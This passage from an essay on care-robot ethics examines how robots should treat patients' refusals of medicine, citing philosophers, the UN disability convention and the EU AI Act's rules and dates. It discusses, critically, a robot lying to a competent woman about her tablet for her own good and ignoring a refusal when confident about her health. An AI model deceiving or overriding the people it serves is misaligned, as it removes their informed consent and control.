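Understanding matters more when somebody has to judge whether a patient has thought through her refusal. That judgment may depend on what dizziness, dependence or an early death would mean to this woman. A robot could ask her good questions and still miss the importance of her answers. Newer language models will probably miss less, so the practical objection should weaken with time, but the philosophical objection would remain because it does not depend on how many mistakes the machine makes.

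### Weighing turns a right into a quantity

Smakman (2016), in *Robots and moral obligations*, argues that robots need no concepts such as right, wrong or obligation. He says people use these concepts partly to motivate one another, but a fully rational robot needs to know only what promotes well-being. On this view, a patient's refusal matters only through its effect on her well-being, so a robot confident enough about her health could ignore it.

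Many Kantians instead treat a patient's right to refuse as a limit on what others may do, and MedEthEx's first clause and Pontier and Hoorn's bonus are both attempts to build such a limit into a calculation. Misselhorn likewise doubts that designers can quantify values such as privacy and intimacy and trade them off against each other. Misselhorn's avatar still ranks values, but uses the patient's own ranking. This answers part of the objection, because a patient who gives up some privacy for her own safety is exercising her right, so nobody is violating it.

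The problem is that the avatar infers what the patient would give up. If she chose safety over privacy in eight of ten scenarios, the robot might conclude that she would accept a camera in her bathroom. Those choices were about other situations, so she hasn't consented to the camera, and the robot should ask her.

Some decisions do require a robot to weigh one person's claim against another's. Suppose one nursing home resident has fallen and another wants help getting to the toilet. Both have a claim to the robot's help, and neither has refused anything. It seems right for the robot to go first to the person in greater danger. A robot could weigh claims like these and still not override a clear refusal.

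### Not weighing is also a choice

Formosa and Ryan ask why a robot would be better if it followed a fixed program and considered nothing morally relevant. Whatever default its designers choose will affect patients.

The table reuses the invented figures for judging capacity in private homes. Of 1,000 refusals of a vital medicine, 50 come from confused patients, and the robot in the last row judges correctly 90% of the time.

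| What the robot does | Considered refusals reported | Confused patients who get help | Confused patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every refusal | 950 | 50 | 0 |
| Reports no refusal | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reports only patients it judges to be confused | 95 | 45 | 5 |

None of these policies is neutral. If a care home already reports every refusal, relying on the robot's judgement would spare 855 people an intrusion but miss five who need help. The case for letting a robot estimate whether a patient understands is strongest here, because the estimate only reduces how often the robot interferes. If the home reports nobody, relying on the same judgement would report 95 considered refusals to help 45 people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is and what the patients agreed to.

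The argument shows that designers cannot avoid moral responsibility by keeping moral reasoning out of the robot, but not that the robot must make the judgement. A written default has the advantage that a patient can read it, object to it and change it before she ever refuses anything, which she cannot do with a judgement the robot makes at the time.

### Will and preferences in the disability convention

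The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities already settles some of this in law. It covers many people who would use a care robot, including people with dementia. Article 12 recognises that they have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. Measures that affect the exercise of legal capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

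Governments and the UN committee that monitors the convention disagree about what this means. In 2014 the committee concluded that states must end systems in which others decide for a disabled person and set up systems that support the person's own decisions. When nobody can establish what someone wants, those helping should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not the person's best interests. The committee also rejects functional tests of capacity, partly because they rely on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge how another person's mind works. That criticism would apply even more strongly to a robot's estimate.

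The committee's interpretation does not bind states. When they ratified the convention, Australia, Canada and the Netherlands declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. England and Wales still use a functional test of capacity and a best-interests standard.

The convention also does not explain what to do when will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested that a person's "will" consists of deep and fairly stable values, while "preferences" are what the person wants now, and that the will should normally prevail. This would tend to favour the earlier wishes of the man with dementia who once wanted every treatment but now pushes the spoon away. But somebody must then decide which wish expresses his will, which is much like assessing his capacity. An avatar's profile or a preference predictor could provide evidence for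 this decision but could not make it for him.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation and will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules. The table shows how the Act applies to care robots as of December 2026. Its dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

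| Rule | Robots affected | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities | Care robots in general | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight and other high-risk rules | Robots that use emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules | Robots that count as high-risk medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safeguards in the separate Machinery Regulation | Robots that count only as machinery | Commission has until August 2028 to add them |

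The ban on manipulation has three conditions, according to BioDiritto, an Italian biolaw website that summarises the Commission's guidelines. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these must materially distort somebody's behaviour, and the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of AI systems that target older people with scams.

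According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, both bans are meant to protect autonomous decisions. But because they require harm, they leave a large gap for care robots. A robot might change what a competent woman does by lying to her about what is in her tablet. If the tablet is good for her, the manufacturer could argue that the robot caused no significant harm. The Act thus gives patients little protection against being deceived for their own good, which is the kind of deception a care robot's designers are most likely to consider.

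Under Recital 73 of the EU AI Act (*artificialintelligenceact.eu*), human oversight of AI systems means that natural persons can "oversee their functioning" and ensure that people use them as intended. Article 14 adds that an overseer must be able to disregard a system's output and stop it. But the overseer need not be the patient. Oversight therefore protects patients from the robot's mistakes but not from a nurse's paternalism, since a nurse could use the same controls to make the robot continue after the patient has told it to stop.

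When the rules start to apply depends on how the law classifies the robot. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. The Act's definition covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, so it could include a robot that judged from a patient's face whether she was refusing out of fear. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices with AI can also fall under the high-risk rules. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, includes a provision that lets the Commission limit some requirements for such devices, including human oversight, where other product law protects people at least as well.

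The amendment moved the main AI requirements for machinery out of the Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the resulting two-year gap and point out that technical standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. They write about workplaces, but a lifting robot that counts only as machinery would be in the same position.

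The Act does not impose a user's obligations on private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. If a daughter buys a robot for her mother and sets it to report every missed tablet, the manufacturer still has duties under the Act, but the daughter has none.

### What the law leaves open

These laws give a robot no authority to force medicine on a patient, and they forbid it to manipulate her in ways that cause significant harm. They don't regulate most of its everyday conduct, including how it words a reminder, whether it waits until she is less tired, whether it mentions her grandchildren, and what it does if the nurse doesn't answer. Neither the convention nor the AI Act specifies how many times a robot may ask again after a competent adult refuses.
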